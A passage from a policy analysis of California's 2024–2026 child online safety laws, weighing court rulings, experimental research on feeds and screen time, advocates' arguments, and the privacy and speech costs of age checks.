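In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) concluded that the companies had not shown that their personalized feeds express any message of their own. A platform makes a judgment about hate speech when it removes it, but not about cat videos when it shows them to someone because that person watched cat videos before. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He added that minors could still search for anything they wanted to see.

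The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could still show the feed rules are unconstitutional. On August 21, he refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California filed its brief in that appeal on October 6, MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports.

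| Part of SB 976 | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parental consent for addictive feeds | Enforceable if the platform knows the user is a minor |
| Default limit of one hour of addictive feed a day | Enforceable |
| Private accounts by default | Enforceable |
| Limits on notifications at night and during school | Blocked since December 2024 |
| Yearly disclosure of how many minors use the platform and have a parent's consent | Blocked since December 2024 |
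| Default setting that hides "like" counts | Blocked since September 2025 |
| Age assurance for all users | Due on January 1, 2027 |

When Newsom signed AB 1709, the main rule of SB 976 had been enforceable for about a year. At that point, it still covered only users a platform actually knew were minors, as the California Attorney General's *Statement of Reasons* explains.

Shekhovtsova is therefore right that nobody could tell by 2026 whether SB 976 worked. Lawmakers were partly responsible, but companies and their trade group had also kept the law out of force for most of 2025, and the court had blocked the one provision that would have shown how many parents consented to personalized feeds. The state still has no way to find out how many do. SB 976 would come close to AB 1709 in practice if few parents consented, but would change very little if nearly all of them did.

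Waiting longer might not have helped much either, because the attorney general had still not finished the age assurance rules in late November. AB 1709 relies on the same rules whenever the device signal is missing, so a delay in finishing them would leave platforms unsure how to comply with either law.

### Experiments that changed a feature

AB 1709 removes features and leaves access in place. Most experiments on social media did the opposite, which makes the exceptions especially useful.

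The best test of feeds comes from the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting adults. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram.

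This is good evidence that ranked feeds keep people on a platform, which is the central premise of AB 1709. The researchers looked at political attitudes, which hardly changed, so the study is not evidence about mental health. The chronological feed also showed people more material from untrustworthy sources, so a feed without an algorithm isn't better in every respect. Facebook in 2020 still consisted largely of posts from friends and followed pages. TikTok depends much more on recommendations, so a similar change there could have a larger effect.

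There is less evidence on autoplay. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner, Ulloa, Sahni and colleagues, 2024) had some of its 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off. Those users watched less each day and in shorter sessions. The sample was small, and the end of an episode that lasts most of an hour is a more natural place to stop than the end of a 20-second clip.

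### Experiments that reduced use

Experiments that limit or stop people's social media use can show whether time spent on it affects how they feel. They are only indirect evidence about AB 1709, because a teenager without a personalized feed may use an app just as much.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

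A much larger experiment during the 2020 election had similar results. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for one. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. Women under 25 seemed to account for most of the Instagram effect, though the researchers called this analysis exploratory. The finding may be relevant to teenage girls, but none took part in the study.

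Thai, Davis, Mahboob and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress*, tested a limit of one hour a day, the same as SB 976's default for addictive feeds. They recruited 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Over three weeks, the students with the limit averaged 78 minutes a day and the others 188. Only the students with the limit came to feel better about their appearance and weight.

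These students knew they were cutting back, and some may have expected to feel better. They had also volunteered, while a 15-year-old whose feed changes because of a state law did not choose the change and may look for a way around it.

One trial did include children, but it limited nearly all recreational screen use. *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2024) studied 89 Danish families with 181 children. Half the families cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. On a 40-point scale of behavioral difficulties, as reported by parents, children in those families improved by 1.67 points relative to children in the other families. The parents knew which group they were in and had cut their own screen time too, so the result could partly reflect parents expecting an improvement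 or paying more attention to their children.

Researchers disagree about what the experiments show. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has caused much of the rise in teenage depression, objected that the average combined very short breaks with longer ones. The objection is reasonable, because a heavy user may feel worse after a day without Instagram but better after three weeks.

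The benefit of a less engaging feed could be hard to detect. Leaving Facebook altogether improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If removing the personalized feed cut use by a fifth, and the benefit depended only on the time saved and was proportional to it, a rough estimate of the improvement would be 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

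The assumptions may well be wrong for the teenagers who worry lawmakers most. If a girl lingers on one dieting video, a recommendation system can send her dozens more. Removing the system could help her even if she spent just as long on the app. Such a benefit would mostly be hidden in an average over all teenagers.

### Evidence from teenagers' ordinary lives

The Legislature presented a disputed question as settled when it wrote in AB 1709's findings that experts "have concluded" that social media harms adolescents enough to affect the mental health of the whole population. Some experts have concluded this, but a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) and found that it did not support this conclusion. The committee did not declare social media safe, and it recommended that the industry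 develop design standards.

Later studies that follow the same children over several years have strengthened the case for concern. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the ages of 9 and 10. When children used social media more than they usually did, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but depressive symptoms did not predict heavier use a year later. This makes it less likely that the link came from unhappy children turning to social media, though something else, such as a bad year at school, could still have caused both.

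*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors* (Xiao, Meng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured compulsive use separately from total screen time in 4,285 American adolescents. Those whose use of social media or phones was highly compulsive or becoming more so had about two to three times the risk of suicidal behavior. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behavior. These findings give some support to AB 1709's focus on features that encourage compulsive use, but the study didn't test whether removing such features reduces that use.

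Facebook's early history gives a reason to doubt that the features explain all of the harm. The platform opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students who had access with students who didn't yet. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at their college, probably because they compared themselves unfavorably with others. Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, and autoplay came years later. If comparison with classmates causes much of the harm, AB 1709 doesn't remove that cause.

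### Australia's minimum age

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. Companies must take reasonable steps to keep them off, and neither children nor parents face a penalty. By April 2026, when the California Assembly analyzed AB 1709, platforms had closed 4.7 million accounts.

That is nearly two accounts for each of the country's about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The total is plausible if many children had accounts on several platforms, but it may also include duplicates and unused accounts. It shows that companies acted on the law, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age, moved to apps outside the ban, or slept better.

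Early comparisons of children before and after the ban are also hard to interpret because the law took effect on December 10, just before Australia's long summer holiday, when children's sleep, screen time and contact with friends change anyway. Australia's online safety regulator planned an evaluation that follows children and parents over several years, which should avoid that problem. But the evaluation will lack an obvious comparison group, because the law covers the whole country at once.

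Australian results are much less relevant to the final version of AB 1709 than they would have been to the April draft. Closing an account removes most personalization, because the platform loses the child's history, but it also removes the child's followers, group chats and posts. If Australian teenagers become happier, researchers will have difficulty telling whether the personalized feed or the rest of the platform was the problem. If they become lonelier, that would be a reason to prefer California's approach, which removes the personalized feed but lets children stay connected to their friends.

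### The Meta settlement

The effects of AB 1709 will be harder to measure because Meta had already agreed to make some of the same changes. On August 25, 2026, California's attorney general, as part of a coalition of 51 attorneys general, announced a proposed settlement of claims that Meta's products harm children. Once a court approves the agreement, Meta must change Instagram and Facebook within months, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

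KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that those changes resemble AB 1709's, including limits on endless scrolling and autoplay for children. It puts the settlement at $18 billion. If Meta limits more than the two features that AB 1709 names, its users may notice the settlement more than the law.

If Meta makes the same changes in nearly every state, researchers can't measure the effect of those changes with the usual comparison between teenagers in California and teenagers in states that have no such law. Suppose that less engaging feeds cut teenagers' time on Instagram by 15 minutes a day in both California and Ohio. The comparison would show no difference, and a careless reader might conclude that AB 1709 had failed, even though removing the features had reduced use in both states.

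Comparing Instagram use before and after AB 1709 takes effect would not isolate its effect, because AB 56's warnings, AB 1043's age signals and SB 976's age assurance requirement are all due to start in California on the same day, January 1, 2027. A drop in use that spring could come from any of the four measures or from the settlement.

TikTok and YouTube would be better to study, because the settlement doesn't bind them. Researchers could compare how long teenagers spend on those two apps in California and in states without similar rules, before and after AB 1709 takes effect. They would still be measuring the combined effect of several California laws. They would also need data from the companies or from a large group of teenagers willing to share records from their phones.

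The lawsuits could unintentionally help researchers study the effects of AB 1709. The companies filed in more than one federal court, so one judge might block the law for YouTube while another lets it apply to TikTok. Researchers could then compare two apps in the same state under the same warnings and age signals, with the ban on addictive features in force for only one.

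## How do child safety advocates answer?

No child safety group seems to have published a reply to Shekhovtsova's commentary. But when it came out, advocates had already spent more than a year arguing about how quickly and strictly California should act, mostly in letters to lawmakers and press statements. They weren't addressing the Reason Foundation, and much of what they wrote is campaign material, but it bears on the same question.

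### Waiting has victims

In September 2025, while AB 1064 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, named three teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. He warned that without proper safeguards "they will not be the last", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). A month earlier, the governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, told a panel that without regulation "we're going to lose more kids," according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills*.

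Attorney General Rob Bonta wanted AB 1064 to ensure that children "are not treated as test subjects" while AI develops (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). This is the most direct challenge to Shekhovtsova's position, because finding out whether a light rule is enough means giving children only that rule and recording what happens to them. But a strict rule also tests children, because if turning off memory makes chatbots miss crises that build up over a week, children will be harmed by that mistake as well.

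The argument also depends on chatbots having contributed to the deaths and on stricter rules preventing some future ones. OpenAI disputes that its chatbot contributed to Adam Raine's death, and research offers little evidence on whether stricter rules would prevent others. Lawmakers also did not treat each month of delay as critical, since most of Adam's Law takes effect almost ten months after Newsom signed it.

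Advocates have sometimes understated the protection children had. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), Steyer said that millions of children were using companion chatbots with "no safety standards, no accountability, and no recourse". By then, SB 243 had required crisis protocols in California for almost three months, and injured users could sue. Steyer may have meant the whole country.

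The Reason Foundation endorsed SB 243's disclosures and crisis protocols, which partly answers the question of what should protect children while researchers collect evidence. But several child safety groups had stopped supporting SB 243 before it became law.

### Why advocates abandoned SB 243

Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed SB 243 in February 2025, when the bill would have restricted harmful engagement tactics and required operators to report instances of harm. In late August, Senator Steve Padilla was still telling fellow legislators that it would prevent "addictive engagement patterns", according to a letter published by the California State Senate (2025). On September 4 the bill's authors accepted amendments that "significantly narrow" its requirements, according to the Senate's floor analysis, and the enacted law contains no rule against such patterns.

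Three days later, Haworth (2025) withdrew the support of Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, and listed four objections. The first has several parts, and Adam's Law later dealt with some of the objections but not others:

| Objection in September 2025 | Under Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Fewer notifications, and a very low bar on sexual content | Default time limits; bans on obscene material and simulated romance |
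| Extra protection only for users known to be minors | Operators must determine ages or protect everyone |
| Exemptions for video games and smart speakers | Probably unchanged, since the June draft kept SB 243's definition |
| No independent audits | Audits every two years, the first due by January 2029 |
| No reports until July 2027 | Unchanged |

Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew, as Mithani reported, and so did the state's pediatricians, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). Haworth called the amended bill "worse than doing nothing" because, according to the letter, it would give families a false sense of protection and set a precedent for other states. However, the state psychiatrists' association and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a project of the civic group California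 Common Cause, still appeared among the bill's supporters on September 10.

When Newsom signed SB 243 in October, Common Sense Media issued a statement celebrating two other new laws, AB 56 and AB 1043. The statement, *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025), does not mention SB 243. Padilla, who wrote SB 243, defended it as "the bedrock for further regulation," Lima-Strong reported, so even he didn't regard it as the final version.

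This is the advocates' best answer to Shekhovtsova because it doesn't depend on outcome data. Anyone can see from the text of SB 243 that its extra protections may miss a 13-year-old who claims to be 20.

But the text can't show how well the law works for the children it does cover. Haworth's claim that the bill was worse than nothing also needs evidence, because it is partly a prediction that parents would become less vigilant, which nobody seems to have tested.

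The Reason Foundation praised SB 243 partly for being narrow, and its review of the 2025 session doesn't seem to address these objections. The foundation could answer that lawmakers should have closed the obvious gaps without adding time limits or rules on memory. That would be reasonable, but the foundation would then be conceding that a legislature may sometimes strengthen a law before it has data on the law's effects.

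Advocates can't say the same about SB 976, which Common Sense Media had not dismissed as too weak. In August 2024, Steyer called it "probably the most important bill" the Legislature had approved that year for children and families (Common Sense Media, 2024). Two years later, Common Sense Media co-sponsored AB 1709, which took away the choice SB 976 had given parents of children under 16, though the group had no data showing that parental consent had failed. Shekhovtsova's complaint is therefore harder to answer for feeds than for chatbots.

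Steyer did raise a new point in Common Sense Media's (2026) statement on AB 1709's passage. He argued that lawsuits had made the industry's own documents public, and that companies' researchers had "proved" that their products hooked children. This is a good reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't show whether requiring a parent's consent would have been enough.

### Parents can't keep up

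Steyer argued for AB 1709 by saying that parents "cannot out-parent an algorithm built in a lab to keep kids scrolling." Newsom made a similar argument at the signing ceremony, where Adam's mother, Maria Raine, held a framed photograph of her son. "Parents can't compete," Newsom said, and he said he wanted to throw away his own four children's devices almost every day, according to Wiener (2026), in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*.

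CITED made a more specific version of the argument for Adam's Law in comments printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, writing that strict default settings help parents "who cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control." A child may use several chatbots, social media apps and games, each with its own settings, which companies keep changing. Protective defaults spare busy parents from finding each setting themselves.

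This argument supports default settings better than it supports AB 1709. A default helps parents who have no time to study the settings, but that doesn't mean the state should overrule parents who have studied them and want to allow a personalized feed. SB 976 already kept the feed off unless a parent consented. To justify going further, advocates would have to show that many parents consent without understanding what they're agreeing to, or because their children wear them down. Both seem plausible, but the state doesn't even know how many parents consent.

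The Reason Foundation agrees that parents need better tools. But when a federal bill proposed to require them, the foundation objected to the bill's "specific design architecture", including time limits, notification switches and parental access to conversations. It would apparently rather let companies decide which controls to build. That keeps parents in charge in principle, but it doesn't address CITED's complaint that parents can't keep up with what the companies build.

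### Companies have the data

Advocates had asked for more information about chatbots long before Shekhovtsova complained that California lacked it. Two of Haworth's objections were about audits and reports. The psychiatrists' association said the annual reports were "of particular importance" because they would track suicidal ideation among minors, but lawmakers had already cut that count from the bill.

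In December 2025, the 42 state attorneys general who wrote to AI companies asked for much more. Their letter urged companies to:

- publish the results of safety tests before releasing a product;
- log incidents publicly, along with what the company did about them;
- publish summary statistics on complaints about flattery;
- let outside researchers test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

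These measures would have partly filled the gap Shekhovtsova describes, though they focus more on how chatbots behave than on what happens to children afterward.

The companies clearly know more than the public does. A coalition letter described by EPIC (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure covers all ages and doesn't measure whether the conversations help or hurt. But OpenAI could presumably work out how many of those users have teen accounts and how often ChatGPT gave them a referral.

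Industry groups also helped create the shortage of evidence. TechNet complained in a letter that SB 243 had no empirical record. In the same letter, it opposed independent audits and noted that lawmakers had removed them from that bill "following industry engagement". TechNet had practical reasons, including cost and the risk of exposing confidential information, and compliance audits wouldn't have measured outcomes. Still, it is awkward to oppose outside scrutiny of a law and then cite the lack of evidence about that law as a reason to wait.

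The Reason Foundation isn't responsible for TechNet's lobbying. But if a lack of evidence counts against regulation, companies have an incentive to keep evidence scarce, and the foundation would have to explain how the state should overcome that. Its main proposal so far is joint research pilots by scholars and companies, which companies could decline to join. It doesn't seem to have proposed requiring companies to disclose outcome data.

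Advocates haven't solved the problem either, since many of them supported Adam's Law, which doesn't require outcome data.

### Voluntary measures came late

Steyer said in March 2026 that lawmakers were doing "what the industry has refused to do". By then, this was an unfair description of the whole industry. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 lists steps taken by six companies. Meta, for example, had introduced summaries of teenagers' chats for parents, limits on which chatbots teenagers could use, and daily time limits. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had added a children's mode with settings locked by a PIN.

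The better argument is that companies acted in response to lawsuits and growing concern, which is how the committee presents the list. Shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company announced on September 2, 2025, that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off memory and receive alerts about acute distress. Character.AI announced its ban on minors only after several families had sued.

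This suggests that companies respond to legal pressure, but the pressure came mostly from lawsuits over harm rather than design rules. Lawsuits were also faster, since OpenAI announced its controls 22 months before most of Adam's Law will apply. In one respect the company went further than the law, which lets an operator offer a child a direct line to a crisis service instead of alerting a linked parent.

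A defender of the Reason Foundation could use this history to argue that, instead of imposing mandates, the law should let companies design their products as they like and make them pay when they hurt someone. But the foundation also proposed a legal defense for companies in Washington and wants a good-faith protection in federal law. Although these measures could reward careful companies, they would also make it harder for families to win the kind of lawsuit that seems to have produced these changes.

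Under voluntary measures, a child's protection also depends on which company's product the child uses. In tests by Brewster and colleagues, general assistants gave crisis referrals far more often than companion apps did. A large company with a reputation to protect may improve after one bad news story, while a small companion app may never get press coverage. The foundation partly answers this objection by favoring clear disclosure and crisis rules, which would also bind small apps, but it prefers to leave further safeguards to companies.

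### The ballot measure

Advocates disagreed most sharply over Common Sense Media's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the two organizations prepared rival ballot initiatives. OpenAI's mostly restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026). On January 9, 2026, the organizations merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

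Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. The measure included age assurance, parental controls, annual risk assessments, independent audits, and bans on advertising to children and simulating romance with them. Much of its content later appeared in Adam's Law. Steyer said competing measures would only confuse voters, and that the group would use any available route, "from the legislature to the ballot."

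Two groups that had worked for stronger laws, CITED and Tech Oversight California, then circulated a letter against the measure, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. They objected that it defined protection for children in terms of "severe harms", which left out emotional distress caused by chatbots. CITED's director, John Bennett, also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. Common Sense Media repeated that the measure would be the strongest in the country but did not directly address the concerns in the letter.

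A wider coalition that included EPIC asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the initiative. It argued that the measure limited families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. The group Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the measure.

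Bennett's other objection is the most relevant to Shekhovtsova's argument. If voters had passed the measure, changing it would have required a two-thirds vote of the Legislature. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appear, Bennett said. Bennett worried about rules that were too weak and Shekhovtsova worries about rules that are too strict, but both have reason to want laws that lawmakers can revise. Common Sense Media's willingness to accept the two-thirds rule is hard to reconcile with how quickly the technology was changing, though the rule would have protected the measure from lobbying to weaken it.

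### Advocates who wanted a different law

Common Sense Media holds that companion chatbots are unsafe for anyone under 18, yet it supported Adam's Law, which lets children of any age use them. In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that a parallel bill with much the same contents as Adam's Law did not go far enough, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). By July, the institute was offering to support SB 1119 if lawmakers added provisions from a New York bill that built on the vetoed AB 1064.

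The teachers' union CFT wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, wanted to stop companies from training AI on children's conversations and from offering unpredictable rewards to keep children engaged. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too, but thought auditing companies every two years would be enough.

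Lawmakers adopted the two-year audits. They also added a ban on simulated romance, which is part of what CFT wanted, but apparently no general ban on simulated friendship. These groups were commenting on drafts. Few child safety advocates seem to have publicly criticized the final amendments, even though those amendments removed punitive damages and the provisions on research data.

Advocates also disagreed about the other laws. Common Sense Media called AB 1043's age signals "a very important victory", but the conservative Family Policy Alliance objected in *California Just Made It Easier for Kids to Lie* that the signals let companies escape responsibility for harm to minors. EPIC opposed AB 1709's original ban on accounts partly because a defeat in court could set a precedent that would hurt later child safety laws. EPIC (2026) praised the final version and credited youth safety advocates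 with helping to change the bill.

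## What could the laws cost in privacy, speech and access?

The lack of evidence that California's laws work would matter less if the laws did no harm. Shekhovtsova's case is stronger if age checks expose people's data, the rules on feeds restrict speech, or companies respond by shutting children out. These risks are real, but some of the most forceful warnings were about a draft of AB 1709 that lawmakers later changed.

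### How age checks would work

Most app users should hardly notice the check, because AB 1043's device signal gives the app only an age bracket, not a facial image or identity document. But nobody confirms the age entered at setup, and self-declared age is regarded as one of the weakest forms of age assurance, according to Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law*.

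The signal won't cover every phone immediately. For devices set up before 2027, operating system makers have until July 1, 2027 to ask for an age, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick. AB 1709 and the age assurance requirement in SB 976 both start on January 1, so for up to six months some platforms may have to check app users in more intrusive ways.

Browsers won't send the age signal. Alajaji (2026) reported for EFF, in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, that lawmakers considered extending the system to browsers and websites through AB 1856 but dropped the idea. If someone uses the same account in an app and in a browser, the platform can rely on the age it received through the app. Otherwise the platform needs another method, and the attorney general's proposed rules under SB 976 let it choose among several.

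| Method | What the user provides | What the platform needs to learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device signal | A birth date or age, entered at setup | An age bracket | Nobody checks the answer |
| Facial estimate | A live image of their face | An estimated age | Large errors near the cutoff |
| Identity document | An image of a license or passport | That the user is an adult, though the document reveals much more | Thieves want it, and some adults have none |
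| Cryptographic proof | A digital credential from an organization that has checked their age | Only that the user is an adult | Someone must have checked their age earlier |

A cryptographic proof can show a website that a person is over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. An organization that already knows the person's age, such as the agency that issued their driver's license, puts a signed credential on their phone, and the phone uses it to produce the proof. EPIC's *SB 976 Hearing Comment* (2025) urged the attorney general to favor such techniques and to put privacy ahead of accuracy.

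Facial estimates require no paperwork, but they are imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, even the most accurate algorithm was off by about three years on average on visa photos. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a platform that accepts anyone estimated to be 18 or older would let through about one in five 15-year-olds. Raising the cutoff to 25 would stop nearly all of them, but about 86% of 21-year-olds would also fail and need another way to prove their age.

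Identity documents are more accurate but more dangerous to store. In October 2025, Discord said attackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that had used them to review age appeals. California's proposed rules also require an appeals process, which could lead platforms to collect the same kind of documents.

The proposed rules are meant to limit the damage. According to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, a platform may not make an identity document the only option. It must collect no more data than it needs, use the data for nothing else, and delete it immediately afterward. Prompt deletion would do a lot to prevent data theft if platforms and their contractors actually do it.

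The attorney general decided against setting a minimum accuracy. California's proposal would instead make each platform publish how well its method identifies minors. Platforms wouldn't have to publish how many adults the method wrongly rejects, so one that classified everyone as a child would get a perfect score. New York's final rules for a similar law do set maximum error rates, as ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* explains.

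### Why adults are affected

A platform can't find the children among its users without checking the adults too. Under the proposed SB 976 rules, an inconclusive check doesn't count, so an adult whose face scan is unclear would have to try another method or appeal.

An adult who refuses every check should still be able to use a platform that offers a version without addictive features. They would lose the personalized feed but could presumably still post, search and follow people. On a platform without such a version, they could lose access altogether. Adam's Law could be more annoying for adults, because a chatbot operator that can't confirm someone's age must apply children's protections to them, including the time limits.

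These burdens will affect some groups more heavily. EFF (2025) told the California Department of Justice that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than others to have current identification. The ban on making documents the only way to verify age partly addresses this objection. But facial age estimates can be less accurate for some groups, and the proposed rules require platforms only to take reasonable measures against that risk.

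### EFF's objection

EFF opposes age checks in general. In May 2026, EFF's *California's Terrible, No Good, Very Bad Social Media Ban* warned that AB 1709 would ban anyone under 16 from social media and force all Californians to submit an identity document or biometric data. It cited early results from Australia, where it said platforms had wrongly barred some adults and smaller platforms had shut down. Lecher reported that EFF also argued the bill was so broad that it would amount to a full ban for teenagers.

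The final text of the law lets a 14-year-old keep an account without addictive features. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) likewise describes the law as narrower than a complete ban. EFF's warning was fair when the bill prohibited accounts, but it now applies only to platforms that decide to exclude children under 16 instead of changing their design.

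EFF's claim about identity documents was too strong even as a prediction, since most app users should need only the device signal. But EFF argues that the signal itself will become more intrusive, because companies will start verifying ages to avoid AB 1043's penalties.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, replied that the law "avoids constitutional concerns by focusing strictly on age assurance, not content moderation", according to Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027*. The law gives companies little legal reason to verify ages, because it requires developers to treat the signal as the main evidence of age and doesn't hold them liable when someone else uses a shared device. EFF's worry is more plausible as a political prediction, because lawmakers will probably face pressure to require proof of age if many children enter false ages.

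EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after lawmakers exempted open-source operating systems and left out browsers. Leaving out browsers keeps websites from routinely receiving everyone's age bracket, but a social media platform then has to use a more intrusive method to determine the age of someone who visits only through a browser.

### EPIC's position

EPIC agrees with EFF that children have a First Amendment right to use social media, but it thinks the state may regulate how platforms work. In its June letter on AB 1709, EPIC (2026) asked lawmakers to prohibit addictive features instead of accounts. It wanted those features off by default for everyone, with an age check only for people who ask to turn them on. Adults who left them off would not have to prove their age.

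EPIC gave practical as well as legal reasons against banning accounts. A ban encourages companies to remove children without changing their product's design, which is how companies were complying in Florida. Children who get around a ban also end up using the adult version, with no protections. According to early Australian data that EPIC cited, seven in ten children under 16 who had accounts before the ban still had them afterward.

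The Assembly Judiciary Committee saw no serious constitutional problem with the ban and relied on an appeals court decision that let Florida's law take effect during a lawsuit. EPIC responded that the Florida decision wasn't final, and it cited nine trial court rulings that had blocked similar laws. Supporters of the ban could also argue, correctly, that removing a feature doesn't stop bullying or constant comparison with classmates, while keeping a child off the platform might. But a ban also cuts children off from friends and communities, and the Australian figures suggest that many children would evade it.

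Lawmakers largely took EPIC's advice. EPIC has also been favorable toward the age checks, and its *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) applauded the proposed rules as protective of both privacy and speech. So two digital rights groups that worry about surveillance disagree about whether a well-designed age check is acceptable, and the answer depends partly on whether one trusts companies to delete the data.

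### Regulating design and regulating speech

The First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict speech, including most speech to and by minors. How strictly a court examines a law depends on what the law targets:

- A law against showing teenagers videos about dieting targets the content of speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.
- A law that closes social media accounts to teenagers restricts speech whatever its content. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.
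- A law that regulates only a product's mechanics may not restrict speech at all, in which case neither test applies.

A ban on autoplay fits fairly well in the last group. Personalized feeds are harder to classify, because choosing what people see can be a form of expression, as when an editor picks the stories for a front page. TikTok compares its feed to the selections that bookstores and television networks make for their customers.

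The companies made a similar argument against SB 976, but Judge Davila concluded in August 2026 that their feeds merely reflect users' interests. The companies had pointed out that employees design and monitor the algorithms, but Davila did not think this made the results expressive. A company can rank videos by how long people will watch without having any opinion of the videos, while a bookseller who recommends a novel usually has some opinion of it.

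That reasoning helps California defend AB 1709, but AB 1709 removed the option of parental consent. That change matters much less under the First Amendment if feeds aren't speech. If a higher court decides they are, the companies can cite SB 976 as proof that the state had a less restrictive option.

Adam's Law may be more exposed to a challenge than AB 1709. Several of its rules concern what a chatbot says, including expressions of romantic interest and excessive praise. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech, which is unsettled.

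### The Age-Appropriate Design Code

California has already had to rewrite one child safety law because of the First Amendment. The Age-Appropriate Design Code, enacted in 2022, covered online services that children were likely to use. It required companies to assess whether their designs could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content.

A district judge blocked the law twice. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit largely reversed the first order but kept the block on the law's assessment requirement. According to EPIC, a single reference to "harmful content" led the court to conclude that the whole requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The state was in effect asking companies to judge which lawful material was bad for children.

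On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the second block on the law's definition of covered services and its rule on estimating ages. The assessments, the limits on using children's data and the restriction on manipulative design remained blocked, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. Lawmakers could therefore see which parts had the best chance of surviving in court.

AB 2246, which Newsom signed on September 10, replaced the old code. The new version drops the assessments and requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). It also lets a child cancel contract terms tied to a design feature. Businesses must either estimate users' ages using AB 1043's signal or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children.

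The rewrite removes an obvious legal weakness, but it also removes a source of better evidence, because the assessments would have made companies write down what they knew about the risks of their designs.

There seem to be no reports of a suit against AB 2246, but one would not be surprising. In late November, NetChoice sued Vermont over its design code, which takes effect at the start of 2027. NetChoice argues that Vermont's age rules are unclear and would push websites to collect sensitive data from all users (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

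### The suits against AB 1709

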